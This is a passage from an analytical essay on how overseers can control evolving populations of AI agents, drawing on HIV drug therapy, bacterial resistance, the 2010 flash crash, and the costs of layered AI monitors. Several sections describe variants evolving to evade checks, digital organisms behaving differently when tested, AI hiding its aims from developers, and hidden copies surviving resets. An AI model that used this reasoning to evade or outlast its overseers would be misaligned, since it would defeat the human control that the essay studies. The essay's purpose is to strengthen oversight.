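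An overseer can also limit how widely a new component spreads until its delayed effects have had time to appear. If only one plant in a hundred may use the new seal for the first twenty years, the compound will have reached about 200 people instead of 20,000 when the first of them fall ill. The overseer doesn't have to predict what the seal will do, but does have to guess how long the delay might be, and the other ninety-nine plants go without a better seal for twenty years.

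## What changes when the overseen population evolves?

An evolving population keeps producing new variants, so the overseer can run out of time to study them. A long trial, such as testing a new pump seal in one plant for twenty years, is a reasonable precaution if new designs are rare. The overseer's checks can also become less reliable the longer it uses them, because variants that evade the checks leave more copies than those that don't.

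### The backlog

Suppose a population produces 50 new variants a day, and an analyst needs two days to study each one. The overseer then needs at least 100 analysts to keep up. A team of 90 finishes only 45 variants a day, so the backlog grows by five a day. After a year, 1,825 variants are waiting and a new one has to wait about 41 days, a delay that grows by another 41 days every year. In 41 days, a variant whose copies double every week multiplies more than fiftyfold.

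Even 100 analysts are too few if the number of new variants changes from day to day. Analysts who run out of work on a quiet day can't start on the next busy day's work early, so the backlog still grows without limit, though more slowly. A few spare analysts prevent this as long as the average number of new variants per day stays steady. If that average doubles every year, as it might in a growing population, the overseer needs 3,200 analysts after five years.

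The calculation also assumes that a study takes the same time no matter how many variants already exist. If analysts have to test each new variant together with every earlier one, a variant that arrives after a year has 18,250 predecessors, and no team of fixed size can keep up. But the 50 variants might be small edits of five designs, in which case perhaps only those five designs need a full study.

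The danger of a backlog depends on whether variants run while they wait to be studied. If they do, the overseer learns about their effects later and later. If every variant must be studied before it runs, a backlog delays improvements, but no unstudied variant runs.

### When monitoring selects

Now suppose a population contains two harmful types. In each generation, monitoring removes 90 per cent of the detectable type and none of the hidden type. If the two otherwise copy themselves equally well, the hidden type gains tenfold on the detectable one in every generation. Starting from one hidden agent for every million detectable ones, the two types reach equal numbers after six generations. If monitoring removes a share *d* of the detectable type each time, then after *n* generations:

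hidden ÷ detectable = starting ratio × (1 ÷ (1 − *d*))ⁿ

Oddly, a better monitor brings equality sooner. Removing 99 per cent takes only three generations, while removing half takes twenty.

Harm may be low even when hidden agents are as common as detectable ones, because there could be only one of each. Suppose a population starts with a million detectable agents and one hidden agent, and monitoring removes 90% of the detectable agents in each generation. If every agent leaves exactly one successor, one agent of each type remains after six generations, and monitoring has removed almost all the harm. If both types instead multiply tenfold before each round of removal, the detectable type stays at a million while the hidden type grows from one to a million. The monitor removes nine million agents in every generation, so its record looks steady even though the total number of harmful agents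 doubles over the six generations.

In that second case, the hidden type would have grown just as fast without any monitoring. Monitoring helps it grow only if removing other agents frees something it can use, such as space on a server. Suppose a company always runs a million agents and replaces each one it removes with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. If one agent is hidden and nearly all the others are detectable, the hidden agent has about half a million descendants after six generations. But if 99 per cent of the agents are harmless, the survivors share only a few vacancies, and the hidden type grows by about 1 per cent in total.

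Selection for hiding is therefore strongest when most of the population would otherwise adopt the harmful behaviour, perhaps because it is advantageous. In the earlier example, the note with advice to skip a slow security check spread because skipping the check saved time. If a monitor deletes every note containing those words, notes with the same advice in other words will spread instead.

Hiding may also reduce the number of copies a type makes. The hidden type gains on the detectable one only if hiding reduces its copies by a smaller share than monitoring removes from the detectable type. If monitoring removes 90 per cent of the detectable type's copies, hiding is an advantage as long as it reduces the hidden type's copies by less than 90 per cent.

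The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves with occasional errors, from evolving to replicate faster. He tested mutants in a separate environment and removed the ones that replicated faster, but replication in the main population sped up anyway. The organisms had evolved to pass the test by holding back from replicating there, though they could not have understood what a test was. Lehman and colleagues retell the story in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers whose evolving programs had surprised them. Because it collects only surprises, we can't use it to estimate how often such tests work as intended. It may also miss many failures, since researchers usually treat them as bugs to fix and don't publish them.

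### Can an overseer prevent variation?

None of this can happen if every copy is identical, because selection then has nothing to choose between. For accidental changes to software, an overseer can get very close to that. Suppose each stored bit has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong. If a computer keeps three copies and goes with the majority, the result is wrong only when at least two copies are wrong:

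3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

That is about three times in a million. Five copies reduce it to about one in a hundred million. With fifteen, a company could copy a file of a trillion bits a million times, probably without a mistake. This assumes that the copies fail independently and that the program counting the votes works. Error-correcting codes achieve the same reliability with far less storage.

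Living cells also correct copying errors. Boudry and Friederich report in *The Selfish Machine* that the basic machinery for copying DNA gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong, and that correction lowers the rate in animals and plants to at most about one in ten billion. The remaining errors are evidently enough for evolution, but computers can copy much more accurately.

Ellen replies in *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* that random copying errors were never the main concern. An AI that learns keeps changing its own code, and these changes aren't accidents. Majority voting then preserves newly learned behaviours as faithfully as the original ones. Reliable copying may even help evolution, because a useful variant can't spread far if its copies soon decay.

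His earlier point that errors get harder to define above the level of stored bits applies even to a program that never changes. For example, a list of forbidden words might include "kill", but "kill bill" could refer to a film, a vote in parliament or the murder of a man called Bill. For a self-sustaining population, an error could lie in how mines, refineries, power stations and data centres affect one another, and there is no correct version of those interactions to compare them with.

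This seems right to me, but an overseer doesn't have to preserve everything its agents learn. It can let them learn during a task and then delete what they learned, or let them change their notes but not their weights. Agents restricted this way would be less useful, and they would fall outside Ellen's argument, which covers only AI that keeps learning and maintains itself.

Hardware is another source of variation. Parts wear out, their replacements differ slightly, and voting among copies of a file doesn't correct this. Ellen says that anyone who denies such a population would evolve must assume that none of quadrillions of variants ever has the slightest advantage. I agree that this assumption is untenable, but slight advantages can take a long time to matter. Ellen quotes a calculation by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a gene with a 3 per cent advantage takes an average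 of 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. At one hardware generation a month, that would take 64 years.

Ellen objects that the calculation doesn't suit AI. Software can spread between existing machines in milliseconds, without waiting for a new generation. A variant's advantage also changes with its surroundings, as with the sickle-cell gene, which protects carriers where malaria is common and is harmful elsewhere. Both points are good, but fast copying also helps an overseer, which can send a correction to every machine it controls just as quickly.

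### Three drugs against HIV

HIV populations evolve inside every infected patient, but doctors have controlled them for about thirty years without studying each new variant. Feder, Harper and colleagues (2021) report in *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance* that nearly all the patients who took the first HIV drugs developed resistant virus within six months. Treatment with three drugs at once, introduced in 1995, turned HIV infection from a fatal disease into a chronic one.

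The usual explanation is a piece of arithmetic. *Turning up the volume on mutational pressure* gives an estimate of 10 billion virions (virus particles) a day in one patient and a mutation rate of 3.4 in 100,000 per letter each time the virus copies its genome. Rounding the rate to 3 in 100,000, a given mutation arises about 300,000 times a day:

10,000,000,000 × 0.00003 = 300,000

If one mutation is enough to defeat a drug, that drug used alone will probably fail. To find how often three given mutations arise together, we multiply by 0.00003 three times and get 0.00027 times a day, or about once in ten years.

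Counting virions makes the virus look more inventive than it is. Most of these mutations arise when the virus copies its genome into a newly infected cell, and the virions that the cell then releases share them. Perelson and Ribeiro (2013), in *Modeling the within-host dynamics of HIV infection*, cite an estimate of 100 million newly infected cells a day, which makes every figure a hundred times smaller:

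| Given mutations arising together | Counting 10 billion virions a day | Counting 100 million infected cells a day |
|---|---|---|
| One | 300,000 a day | 3,000 a day |
| Two | 9 a day | once in 11 days |
| Three | once in 10 years | once in 1,000 years |

The mutation rate of 3 in 100,000 letters per generation is fairly accurate. Zanini, Puller and colleagues (2017), in *In vivo mutation rates and the landscape of fitness costs of HIV-1*, measured 1.2 mutations per 100,000 letters per day in untreated patients. At 1.8 days per viral generation, that is about 2 in 100,000 per generation, which agrees with laboratory measurements. Using 2 instead of 3 makes the triple mutation about three times rarer. It is even rarer if only one of the three possible changes to a letter gives resistance.

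The calculation assumes that each drug needs its own mutation, that the mutations arise independently, and that the virus starts with none of them. The last assumption is often false. Zanini and colleagues explain that a harmful mutation settles at a frequency equal to its mutation rate divided by the disadvantage it causes, so a mutation that puts the virus at a 1 per cent disadvantage each day would be present in about 0.1 per cent of virions. Hedskog, Mild and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamics of HIV-1 Quasispecies during Antiviral Treatment Dissected Using Ultra-Deep Pyrosequencing*, found a mutation that makes HIV resistant to the drug lamivudine in four of five samples from untreated patients, at 0.07 to 0.09 per cent. Most other resistance mutations were too rare to detect. Under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, the simulations in *Optimal Timing and Duration of Induction Therapy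 for HIV-1 Infection* produced some virus with three resistance mutations before treatment began. HIV can also assemble a resistant genome from parts of two others, so the mutations don't all have to arise in one virus.

A virus that resists one of three drugs can still be suppressed by the other two. According to Perelson and Ribeiro, each infected cell infects about eight others early in an untreated infection. Suppose each drug blocks 95 per cent of new infections, and that their effects multiply. One drug reduces the eight to 0.4, so the virus dwindles, but each cell infected by a mutant that resists this drug again infects eight others. If the patient takes all three drugs, that number falls to 8 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.02. For a mutant that resists two of them, it is 0.4.

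Treatment can fail even when the virus doesn't resist all three drugs. Pennings (2012), in *Standing Genetic Variation and the Evolution of Drug Resistance in HIV*, cites a British study of 4,306 patients in which 13 per cent had resistant virus after two years. In 7 per cent of patients the virus resisted only one class of drug, and in 1 per cent it resisted three. Pennings suggests that a single mutation can sometimes be enough for treatment to fail, and that drug combinations work mainly by keeping the viral population small, so that fewer mutations arise.

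Feder and colleagues look for the explanation in gaps in drug coverage. After a missed dose, some drugs leave the body before others, and some drugs hardly reach the brain even when taken on schedule. The virus may then face one drug at a time and can acquire resistance step by step. In one trial they describe, 79 of 327 patients developed resistance within two years. In 35 of them, the virus resisted only lamivudine, which outlasts the other two drugs and reaches the brain better. In another group, doctors replaced one of the other drugs with a version that lasted longer and reached more of the body, and only 19 of 326 patients developed resistance. Feder and colleagues tried one model for gaps in time and another for gaps in space, but neither reproduced all the clinical data.

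For an overseer of AI, this suggests running independent checks at the same time and everywhere the systems run. Suppose there are three independent checks, and one variant in 100,000 can evade any given one. Then only one in 10¹⁵ can evade all three. But if the overseer introduces the checks one after another, or if some data centre runs only one of them, variants can evolve to evade them one at a time. When variants keep evading the same check, the overseer may need to extend the other checks.

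The number of drugs matters less than how well they suppress the virus. The World Health Organization (WHO) now allows some patients to switch to two drugs, lamivudine and the newer dolutegravir, once three have made the virus undetectable. More than 96 per cent of people on treatment in HIV programmes supported by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) have the virus suppressed, according to CDC's *Monitoring HIV Drug Resistance Fact Sheet*. Resistance still occurs, however. WHO's *HIV drug resistance* (2024) cites a few surveys of people whose virus was not suppressed by dolutegravir-based treatment. They found resistance to the drug in 3.9 to 8.6 per cent, and in as many as 19.6 per cent of one group with a long history of treatment.

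The drugs also do not eliminate HIV. Perelson and Ribeiro cite an estimate that the virus can lie dormant in a patient's cells for as long as 60 years, so treatment has to continue for life. HIV is therefore good evidence against the claim that evolution defeats all control, but this control lasts only while somebody keeps supplying the drugs.

### Why bacteria are harder

Antibiotics have had less lasting success. Drug-resistant bacteria directly caused an estimated 1.27 million deaths in 2019. Feder and colleagues point out that bacteria often have mutations that protect against several classes of drug, whereas HIV's mutations don't work across classes.

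Bacteria also pass genes to one another, sometimes between species. A plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria can exchange, may carry genes for resistance to several antibiotics. If one bacterium in 100,000 picks up a plasmid that protects against three drugs, then one in 100,000 resists all three, rather than one in 10¹⁵.

Coverage is also worse, because no single controller decides who uses which drug. Bacteria in soil, farm animals and healthy people encounter antibiotics that nobody intended for them, often one at a time.

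Tuberculosis is an exception among bacterial diseases. The bacteria that cause it hardly ever exchange genes, and doctors cure most patients by giving several drugs together for months. Drug combinations work much better when resistance has to arise one mutation at a time than when a pathogen can acquire several resistance genes at once, and this difference seems to matter more than whether the pathogen is a virus or a bacterium.

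AI agents that share code are like bacteria that share plasmids, because a single edit to a shared library could help a thousand agents get past several checks at once. Boudry and Friederich argue that sharing innovations across lineages weakens natural selection because it tangles the lines of descent. That may be true of selection among whole AI systems, but selection can still act powerfully on the pieces they share, as it does in bacteria.

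### Designed variants, inspection and resets

Unlike HIV, which can't plan its mutations, an AI agent that knows about three checks could write a variant that evades all of them at once. We can't estimate that risk by multiplying three small probabilities. Independent checks still help, because the agent has to find out about each one and work out how to evade it. But how much they help depends on what the agent knows and can do, which an overseer can't measure by counting random errors.

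Boudry and Friederich regard intelligent direction as the most important difference between AI development and ordinary natural selection, and they emphasise direction by people. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by controlling which ones reproduce. Such control is a good answer to Ellen's argument that selection will eliminate checks that slow a population's growth. Selection can eliminate checks that agents carry with them, but if a check decides which agents get copied, selection favours agents that pass it.

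Selective breeding can still produce harmful traits. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that people can act only on "external and visible characters". Breeders had complete control over pugs' reproduction, but in selecting for flat faces they produced dogs that struggle to breathe. Breeders may also deliberately select for dangerous traits, as armies might when they choose AI systems for lethality.

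An AI system might also work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system must already be selfish, so natural selection wouldn't have made it so. They admit this would be small consolation after a catastrophe. It makes little difference to an overseer whether selection or planning produced the deception.

A company can inspect every AI agent it runs and restore an earlier population from a backup, which doctors cannot do with the viruses in a patient. Inspection is limited, though, because people understand little of what they find. In the earlier example, the company has a million agents, nearly all of the detectable harmful type. If it replaces each agent it removes with a fresh copy of a harmless original, instead of a copy of a survivor, there is still only one hidden agent after six generations, and almost all the others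 are copies of the original. Resetting the whole population would remove the hidden agent too, even though no monitor had detected it.

A reset can fail if a hidden variant survives on a machine that isn't on the overseer's list, or in shared notes that the restarted agents read, much as dormant HIV lets the infection return when treatment stops. It can also fail if the original contains the flaw. Nobody can restore a physical industry from a backup. Once the durable pump seals are in every plant, somebody has to find them, make replacements and fit them.

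Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems that copied themselves without human supervision and competed for resources could become a grave danger. They compare this to domestic animals going feral, though they think intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. Either way, the overseer would lose much of the benefit of a reset, because restoring the agents it knows about doesn't affect copies it can't find.

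## Must an overseer match every variation?

An evolving population can produce variants faster than anyone can study them, but many may need no response. The most serious objection to a simple reading of Ashby's law is that only variety that threatens an essential variable needs a response. Like a thermostat, an overseer of AI might be able to ignore nearly everything else.

### Four harmful disturbances out of 64

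Suppose a fleet of agents can produce 64 different disturbances, four of which would leak customer data. The response "stop" prevents the leak in all four cases, so the overseer needs only two responses, "stop" and "continue". The counting bound would give a minimum of 64 ÷ 2 = 32 different outcomes, yet all 64 cases end in the same outcome, with the data still inside the company.

As in the butler puzzle, the bound doesn't apply because one response can give the same outcome for several disturbances. If we only care about whether data leak, "continue" gives the same outcome for 60 of the disturbances. Those 60 may differ in many other ways, such as which files the agents open or how long a task takes, and the overseer lets all of that variety through.

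The overseer still has to recognise the four harmful disturbances. An overseer who stopped the fleet after every disturbance wouldn't need to recognise anything, but the agents would never finish any work. Once somebody knows which disturbances are harmful, telling them from the harmless ones takes only about 0.34 bits per disturbance on average, compared with 6 bits to identify which of the 64 has happened.

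Identifying the four harmful disturbances is a separate task. There are 635,376 ways to choose four disturbances from 64, so an overseer who knows only that four are harmful needs about 19 bits of information to identify them. That is very little, but getting it may take experiments or accidents, and an evolving population can keep adding new disturbances.

Oversight is much easier if the harmful disturbances have something in common. If all four involve sending a file to an outside address, one rule catches them and would probably catch a fifth that nobody has seen yet. If they have nothing in common, as in Ellen's comparison with hash functions, the overseer needs a list, which won't include the fifth.

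### Variety at different scales

Ashby's law covers the number of responses a controller has but not their size. *From Big Data To Important Information* (2016) points out that a large controller need not respond to microscopic differences in its environment, and that sometimes none of its responses is strong enough to counter a large force. An overseer with a thousand pause buttons, one for each agent, might still be unable to cut the power to the building.

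Alexander Siegenfeld and Yaneer Bar-Yam present a multiscale law of requisite variety in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*. Scale means roughly how many parts act together. Under the law, a controller needs at least as much variety as its environment at every scale, counting only differences that need different responses. For example, a single national education policy will fail towns with different needs, and trade policy will fail if each town sets its own.

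Suppose four supervisors each oversee one group of agents and can either pause it or let it run, which gives each of them 1 bit of variety. Their variety at each scale, in bits, depends on how they coordinate:

| How the supervisors act | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 3 | Scale 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each independently | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In two pairs | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

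Every row adds up to 4. *The Inherent Instability of Disordered Systems* (2018) gives the general rule that a system of *N* parts, each with variety *v*, has a total variety of *Nv* across all scales, however the parts are organised. Coordination therefore adds variety at large scales and removes it at small ones.

Supervisors who act independently can pause any combination of the four groups, which is ideal for unrelated faults. But if a fault spreads between groups and only a simultaneous pause will contain it, they need 1 bit of variety at scale 4, meaning a single choice to pause or not that applies to all four groups together. They have none because they don't coordinate. Supervisors who act only on a common order can pause everything at once, but can't pause one faulty group and leave the other three running.

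The law describes how parts behave together, whatever the cause. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam note that two unconnected thermostats will switch on at the same time if their rooms get cold at the same time. Similarly, four supervisors who all see the same alarm may pause their groups at the same moment without being told to. Someone has to coordinate them only when at least one of them can't see that a joint pause is necessary.

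A company can have both kinds of control if it gives each supervisor more variety. Suppose the supervisors keep their local pause buttons and also carry out a separate company-wide command. If the local and company-wide decisions vary independently, each supervisor has 2 bits. Together the supervisors have 5 bits at scale 1 and 1 bit at each larger scale, for a total of 8 bits across all scales.

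The same arithmetic applies to the agents. The forty independent agents in the earlier example had 80 bits of variety, all at the smallest scale. If all forty always do the same thing, they have only 2 bits, but at every scale from 1 to 40, so the total across scales is still 80. The overseer of a uniform fleet therefore needs a response large enough to deal with all forty agents at once.

### Attenuation and amplification

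The British management theorist Stafford Beer turned Ashby's law into advice for organisations. Managers have far less variety than the organisations they run, so Beer recommended attenuating the variety that reaches them and amplifying their responses. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, apply this advice to companies that use AI agents. Their framework draws on four disciplines: control theory for single agents, complex systems theory for groups of agents, cybernetics for the people who supervise them, and operations engineering for the fleet as a whole. For supervision, they propose the condition:

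human variety × gain ≥ agent variety

The gain is the factor by which tools such as automatic sorting and summaries multiply what people can handle. The condition has to hold at the busiest moment, not just on average. If we measure variety in decisions an hour, the reviewer in the earlier example can handle 60 and the forty agents produce 14,400, so the gain must be at least 240. If the agents are restricted so that only one action in a hundred could do any harm, 144 decisions an hour are left to review and a gain of 2.4 is enough.

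Telukunta and colleagues argue that unaided human oversight fails "mathematically, not managerially" because agents' variety grows combinatorially while human variety is fixed. This follows only if the variety that needs a response grows too, and much of the growth could be as harmless as the 60 disturbances. Their entropy version of the condition requires the entropy of the overseer's responses to be at least as large as the information those responses carry about the agents. Every overseer meets this condition, even one who ignores the agents. The version with the gain is a more useful test, provided someone has measured how much of the agents' variety matters.

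AI monitors can provide some of the amplification. Attenuation depends more on how a company designs its fleet, and each method has drawbacks.

An agent with ten tools can combine them in 1,023 ways, compared with seven for an agent with three. Under the CASE framework, a gateway checks every tool use against the agent's own permissions, so malicious instructions hidden in a document can't give the agent new powers. But an agent with few permissions has to hand unusual jobs back to a person, and people who tire of this may grant broad permissions just in case.

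Standard interfaces let an overseer check every message between agents against the same rules. Telukunta and colleagues would also block any workflow that uses a shared channel its builders haven't declared. But a standard message format has no field for a problem nobody expected, and a flaw in the interface affects every agent that uses it.

Isolation limits how far a failure can spread. If each failure causes *k* more on average, and *k* is below 1, one failure leads to an expected total of 1 ÷ (1 − *k*) failures. The total is 2 when *k* is 0.5 and 10 when *k* is 0.9. At 1 or above, a failure can keep spreading until it runs out of agents to affect. Dividing 1,000 agents into 20 groups of 50 limits a failure to 50 agents, if the isolation holds, and reduces the number of interacting pairs from 499,500 to 24,500. However, the groups can't share work or useful discoveries. If they evolve,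 they may also diverge, and the overseer would then have to understand twenty kinds of agent instead of one.

Slower replication gives analysts more time to study new variants. Telukunta and colleagues describe a paradox in the automatic launching of new agents, which they call zero-touch deployment. The better the automation works, the faster the fleet outgrows its overseers, since doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the number of pairs of agents. They want companies to keep automating and to expand oversight as they do. Limiting launches would be simpler, but the company would lose the work the extra agents could have done, and its competitors might not limit theirs. A limit could also delay replacements for faulty agents.

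Using fewer model versions leaves fewer variants to study but makes failures more likely to coincide. Suppose ten services each fail on one day in a hundred. If they fail independently, all ten will fail on the same day about once in 10²⁰ days. If they run on one model and always fail together, all ten will fail about once in a hundred days. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so a company that looks only at averages won't notice the difference.

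Chin and colleagues worry about this on the scale of whole societies. They cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88 per cent of the market for business access to language models by late 2025. They recommend more competition, and obligations that grow with society's dependence on a company. Bank regulators already do something similar. Their capital rules for the most important banks include a top category that they keep empty to deter any bank from growing into it.

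The CASE framework likewise calls for different underlying models at critical points. Using different models partly reverses the attenuation, because the overseer has more models to understand. It is worthwhile if a simultaneous failure everywhere would be worse than an occasional failure in a model that nobody had time to study.

Telukunta and colleagues also examined public records of agent failures and found that 82 per cent involved more than one of their four levels. None of the 22 tools they assessed fully covered the interactions among agents. Because the team designed the categories and sorted the evidence itself, the findings support paying attention to interactions more strongly than they support adopting this framework.

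### The flash crash

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The trading programs involved were ordinary algorithms, not AI, but they reacted to one another much faster than people could follow. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official report by the US market regulators CFTC and SEC, found that the main share indices were already down more than 4 per cent that day when they suddenly fell another 5 to 6 per cent.

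*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes a report's account of the crash. At 2.32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, so it sold faster when other traders traded more. By 2.45 p.m., less than 1 per cent of the morning's buy orders remained. The price then fell by more than 1 per cent in about half a second.

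At that point, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Many traders leave stop orders, instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and these sales can push the price down far enough to set off more stop orders. The safeguard activates when such a cascade would move the price by more than a set amount, which was six index points for the E-mini. During the pause, traders could still place, change or cancel orders. An auction then set a new starting price. Prices stabilised, and by 3.08 p.m. the E-mini had almost returned to its level before the fall.

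This one response covered anything the 8,300 accounts active in the market around that time might do. The safeguard didn't need to identify the seller or explain the fall, which took regulators almost five months. In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, SEC official Gregg Berman (2010) recalled that the data-driven part of the work on the share markets alone took three months.

It is harder to establish that the pause caused the recovery. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause did so by giving traders time to supply the missing orders, but the company had an interest in saying this. One fact in favour of this explanation is that the fund sold about half of its contracts after 2.45 p.m., while the price was rising, so the recovery didn't depend on the fund having finished selling.

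The pause applied only to the E-mini, and many individual shares kept falling. Between 2.40 and 3 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60 per cent above or below their 2.40 prices. Some shares sold for a penny or less. Berman explained that many firms had their own trading pauses, which started at different times and worked in different ways. He compared the result to a stadium in which half the crowd is standing and half is sitting.

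Each firm could protect itself by withdrawing, but together they left the market without buyers. In terms of the multiscale law, there were many small-scale controls, since each firm could stop its own trading, but no large-scale control that could pause an individual share across the whole market. Regulators soon approved one, a market-wide pause in any covered share whose price moved by 10 per cent or more within five minutes.

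Larger stops can cause problems too. On 24 August 2015, safeguards kept nearly half of the securities held by exchange-traded funds from opening on time on the New York Stock Exchange. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, the funds' prices fell sharply, and 19 per cent of the funds lost at least a fifth of their value. Investors presumably found it hard to judge what the funds were worth when so many of the underlying shares weren't trading.

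### When can an overseer stop AI?

A futures market is unusually easy to stop because everyone can measure the price, every E-mini trade goes through one exchange, and a five-second pause does little damage. An overseer of AI systems may have none of these advantages.

A person or an automatic trigger must detect when to stop the fleet. Suppose a detector recognises 90 per cent of harmful disturbances and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of harmless ones. If four disturbances in 64 are harmful, it gives about three false alarms for every 3.6 real ones, which is probably tolerable. If only four in 64,000 are harmful, it gives about 3,200 false alarms for the same 3.6 real ones. An overseer who stops the fleet for nearly 900 false alarms for each real one will soon ignore the detector. A slow poison like the one from the pump seals may not trigger an alarm at all.

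Stopping must also leave the system in a safe state. An agent that stops halfway through changing a database can leave it unusable. The CASE framework therefore requires interventions that can return an agent to safety from any state it could reach. It also recommends drills in which engineers shut down agents or feed them corrupted data, to check that the safeguards work.

Even when a stop is safe and effective, society must be able to bear the cost. Suppose stopping a fleet for a day would prevent a possible loss of $10 billion. If the stop costs $1 million, it is worthwhile on average if the chance of the loss is above 0.01 per cent. If so many businesses come to rely on the fleet that a day without it costs $1 billion, the chance has to be above 10 per cent. The stop button works as well as before, but the overseer needs much stronger evidence to justify pressing it. In Chin and colleagues'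 terms, the overseer's intrinsic variety is unchanged but its effective variety has fallen.

The payments company Klarna is a mild example of such dependence. Its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, and the company sharply reduced its hiring. Chin and colleagues report that service then deteriorated, especially in unusual cases, and that Klarna had to recruit people again. This would have been harder if nobody still knew how to do the job. Chin and colleagues recommend giving AI systems responsibility in small, reversible steps and keeping a plan for doing the work without them. They also warn that some systems may become too expensive to replace, or may run where nobody can switch them off.

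An overseer loses less by stopping only part of what the agents do. Telukunta and colleagues suggest an error budget. If a company accepts one bad decision in a thousand, its budget for 100,000 decisions is 100 bad ones. As the agents use up the budget, they lose autonomy and people review more of their work. This lets the company respond before an emergency, but only to errors that somebody detects.

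Ellen's argument that a self-sustaining AI couldn't pause itself for inspection doesn't apply to a human outside the system, who can switch off a data centre and examine its files on a separate computer. But humans can't observe interactions in paused code either. Restarting a few copies in isolation won't reveal effects that appear only when the whole population is running.

A human overseer also has to know when to stop the system and deal with the consequences, which may be harder for a human than for an AI because people depend on the services. That dependence can gradually reduce the advantage of being outside the system. If hospitals, power stations and the computers people use for inspection all rely on the same AI population, switching it off would also disable the inspectors. If the population could make its own chips and electricity, as Landry and Ellen imagine, people could no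 longer stop it by withholding supplies. They would have to find the machines and shut them down faster than the population could replace them.

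## Can AI overseers supply the missing capacity?

Companies can check far more actions by using AI monitors, which are AI systems that check what other AI systems do. In the earlier example, forty agents took 14,400 actions an hour and a human reviewer could check 60 of them. If a monitor needs five seconds per action, twenty monitors could check them all. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports costs of about $4 an hour for an AI research agent and $150 an hour for a human researcher. As a rough estimate based on those rates, the twenty monitors would cost $80 an hour, while the 240 people needed to do the same job would cost $36,000. In *Automated alignment researchers*, the AI company Anthropic reported a higher cost for an earlier set of research agents, $22 an hour including model training. At that rate, the monitors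 would still cost only $440 an hour.

AI overseers can also respond sooner and in more ways. A reviewer who sampled 1 per cent of actions did not reach even odds of detecting the lineage that doubled every hour until its seventh hour, when 64 copies were running. A monitor that reads every action could find it in the first hour, when only one copy is running. A person who chooses among four responses 60 times an hour has at most 120 bits of variety an hour, whereas monitors that choose among the same four for every action have up to 28,800.

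AI monitors don't help with a machine that sends no logs. Because they are AI components themselves, they can fail or drift like the agents they check, so they need their own monitors, which must be monitored in turn.

### The cost of layered monitoring

Suppose each layer of monitoring costs a fraction *c* of the layer below it. The first layer costs *c* times as much as the agents, the second *c*² times as much, and so on. If *c* is below 1, the total for infinitely many layers is finite:

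*c* + *c*² + *c*³ + … = *c* ÷ (1 − *c*)

| Cost of each layer, relative to the one below | Total cost, relative to the agents |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 900% |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Ellen's claim that it takes several units of code to monitor one means that *c* is greater than 1. If *c* is 2, ten layers of overseers are together 2,046 times the size of the agents. Stopping early doesn't help much, because each layer is bigger than the one it monitors, so the layer left unmonitored is the one that needs the most monitoring.

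Ellen is probably right about *c* if the monitors have to track every physical effect. A circuit simulator carries out thousands of calculations to reproduce one transistor switching on, and each calculation switches many other transistors. Those transistors also give off heat and wear out, and the monitors would have to track those effects.

Checking whether work has a defined property can take far less time than doing the work. An agent may spend several minutes choosing what to buy, but a program can compare the price with a spending cap in a fraction of a second. Finding a school timetable without clashes may take hours, but a program can check a finished one in a single pass.

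Many tasks fall between these extremes. If the only way to check a piece of research is to repeat it, *c* is 1 and the total has no limit. Repeating one project in ten brings *c* down to 0.1, but then a mistake in a single project has a 90 per cent chance of being missed.

AI monitors may be easier to oversee than AI agents because they need fewer powers. A monitor that can only raise an alarm can't spend money or copy itself. It fails mainly by not raising an alarm when it should, and an overseer can test for this by planting known violations among the real actions. Planting one for every thousand real actions adds only about 0.1 per cent to the monitor's work, but the test covers only the kinds of violation that somebody thought to plant.

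That limit applies to every layer. An extra 11 per cent could pay for checking that every monitor measures the fifty listed pollutants correctly, without anyone learning about the fifty-first compound. Ellen's claim therefore holds for an overseer that must track everything, but an overseer with a good list of properties can afford as many layers as it likes. The calculation doesn't show whether anyone can write a good enough list.

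### A million agents and one person

If each overseer can handle 100 subordinates, three layers are enough to connect a million agents to one person. Ten thousand monitors watch the agents, 100 supervisors watch the monitors, and the person watches the supervisors. The 10,100 AI overseers add about 1 per cent to the population, in line with the formula for *c* = 0.01. One more layer would connect the person to 100 million agents.

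The hierarchy works only because each layer summarises. Suppose each of the million agents is working, waiting, stuck or misbehaving. Recording their states takes 2 bits per agent, or 2 million bits. If every overseer passes up one of four messages, the person receives 100 messages, or 200 bits, so the summaries have discarded 99.99 per cent of the information.

The rule for summarising determines what this leaves out. Suppose a monitor reports trouble only when more than five of its 100 agents are misbehaving. If three agents under every monitor misbehave, 30,000 agents are misbehaving and no monitor reports it. Each layer could solve this by passing up the number of misbehaving agents, and 20 bits are enough for any total up to a million. The total doesn't identify the agents, but if every layer keeps its records, the person can find one in three steps by choosing a supervisor, then a monitor,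 then an agent.

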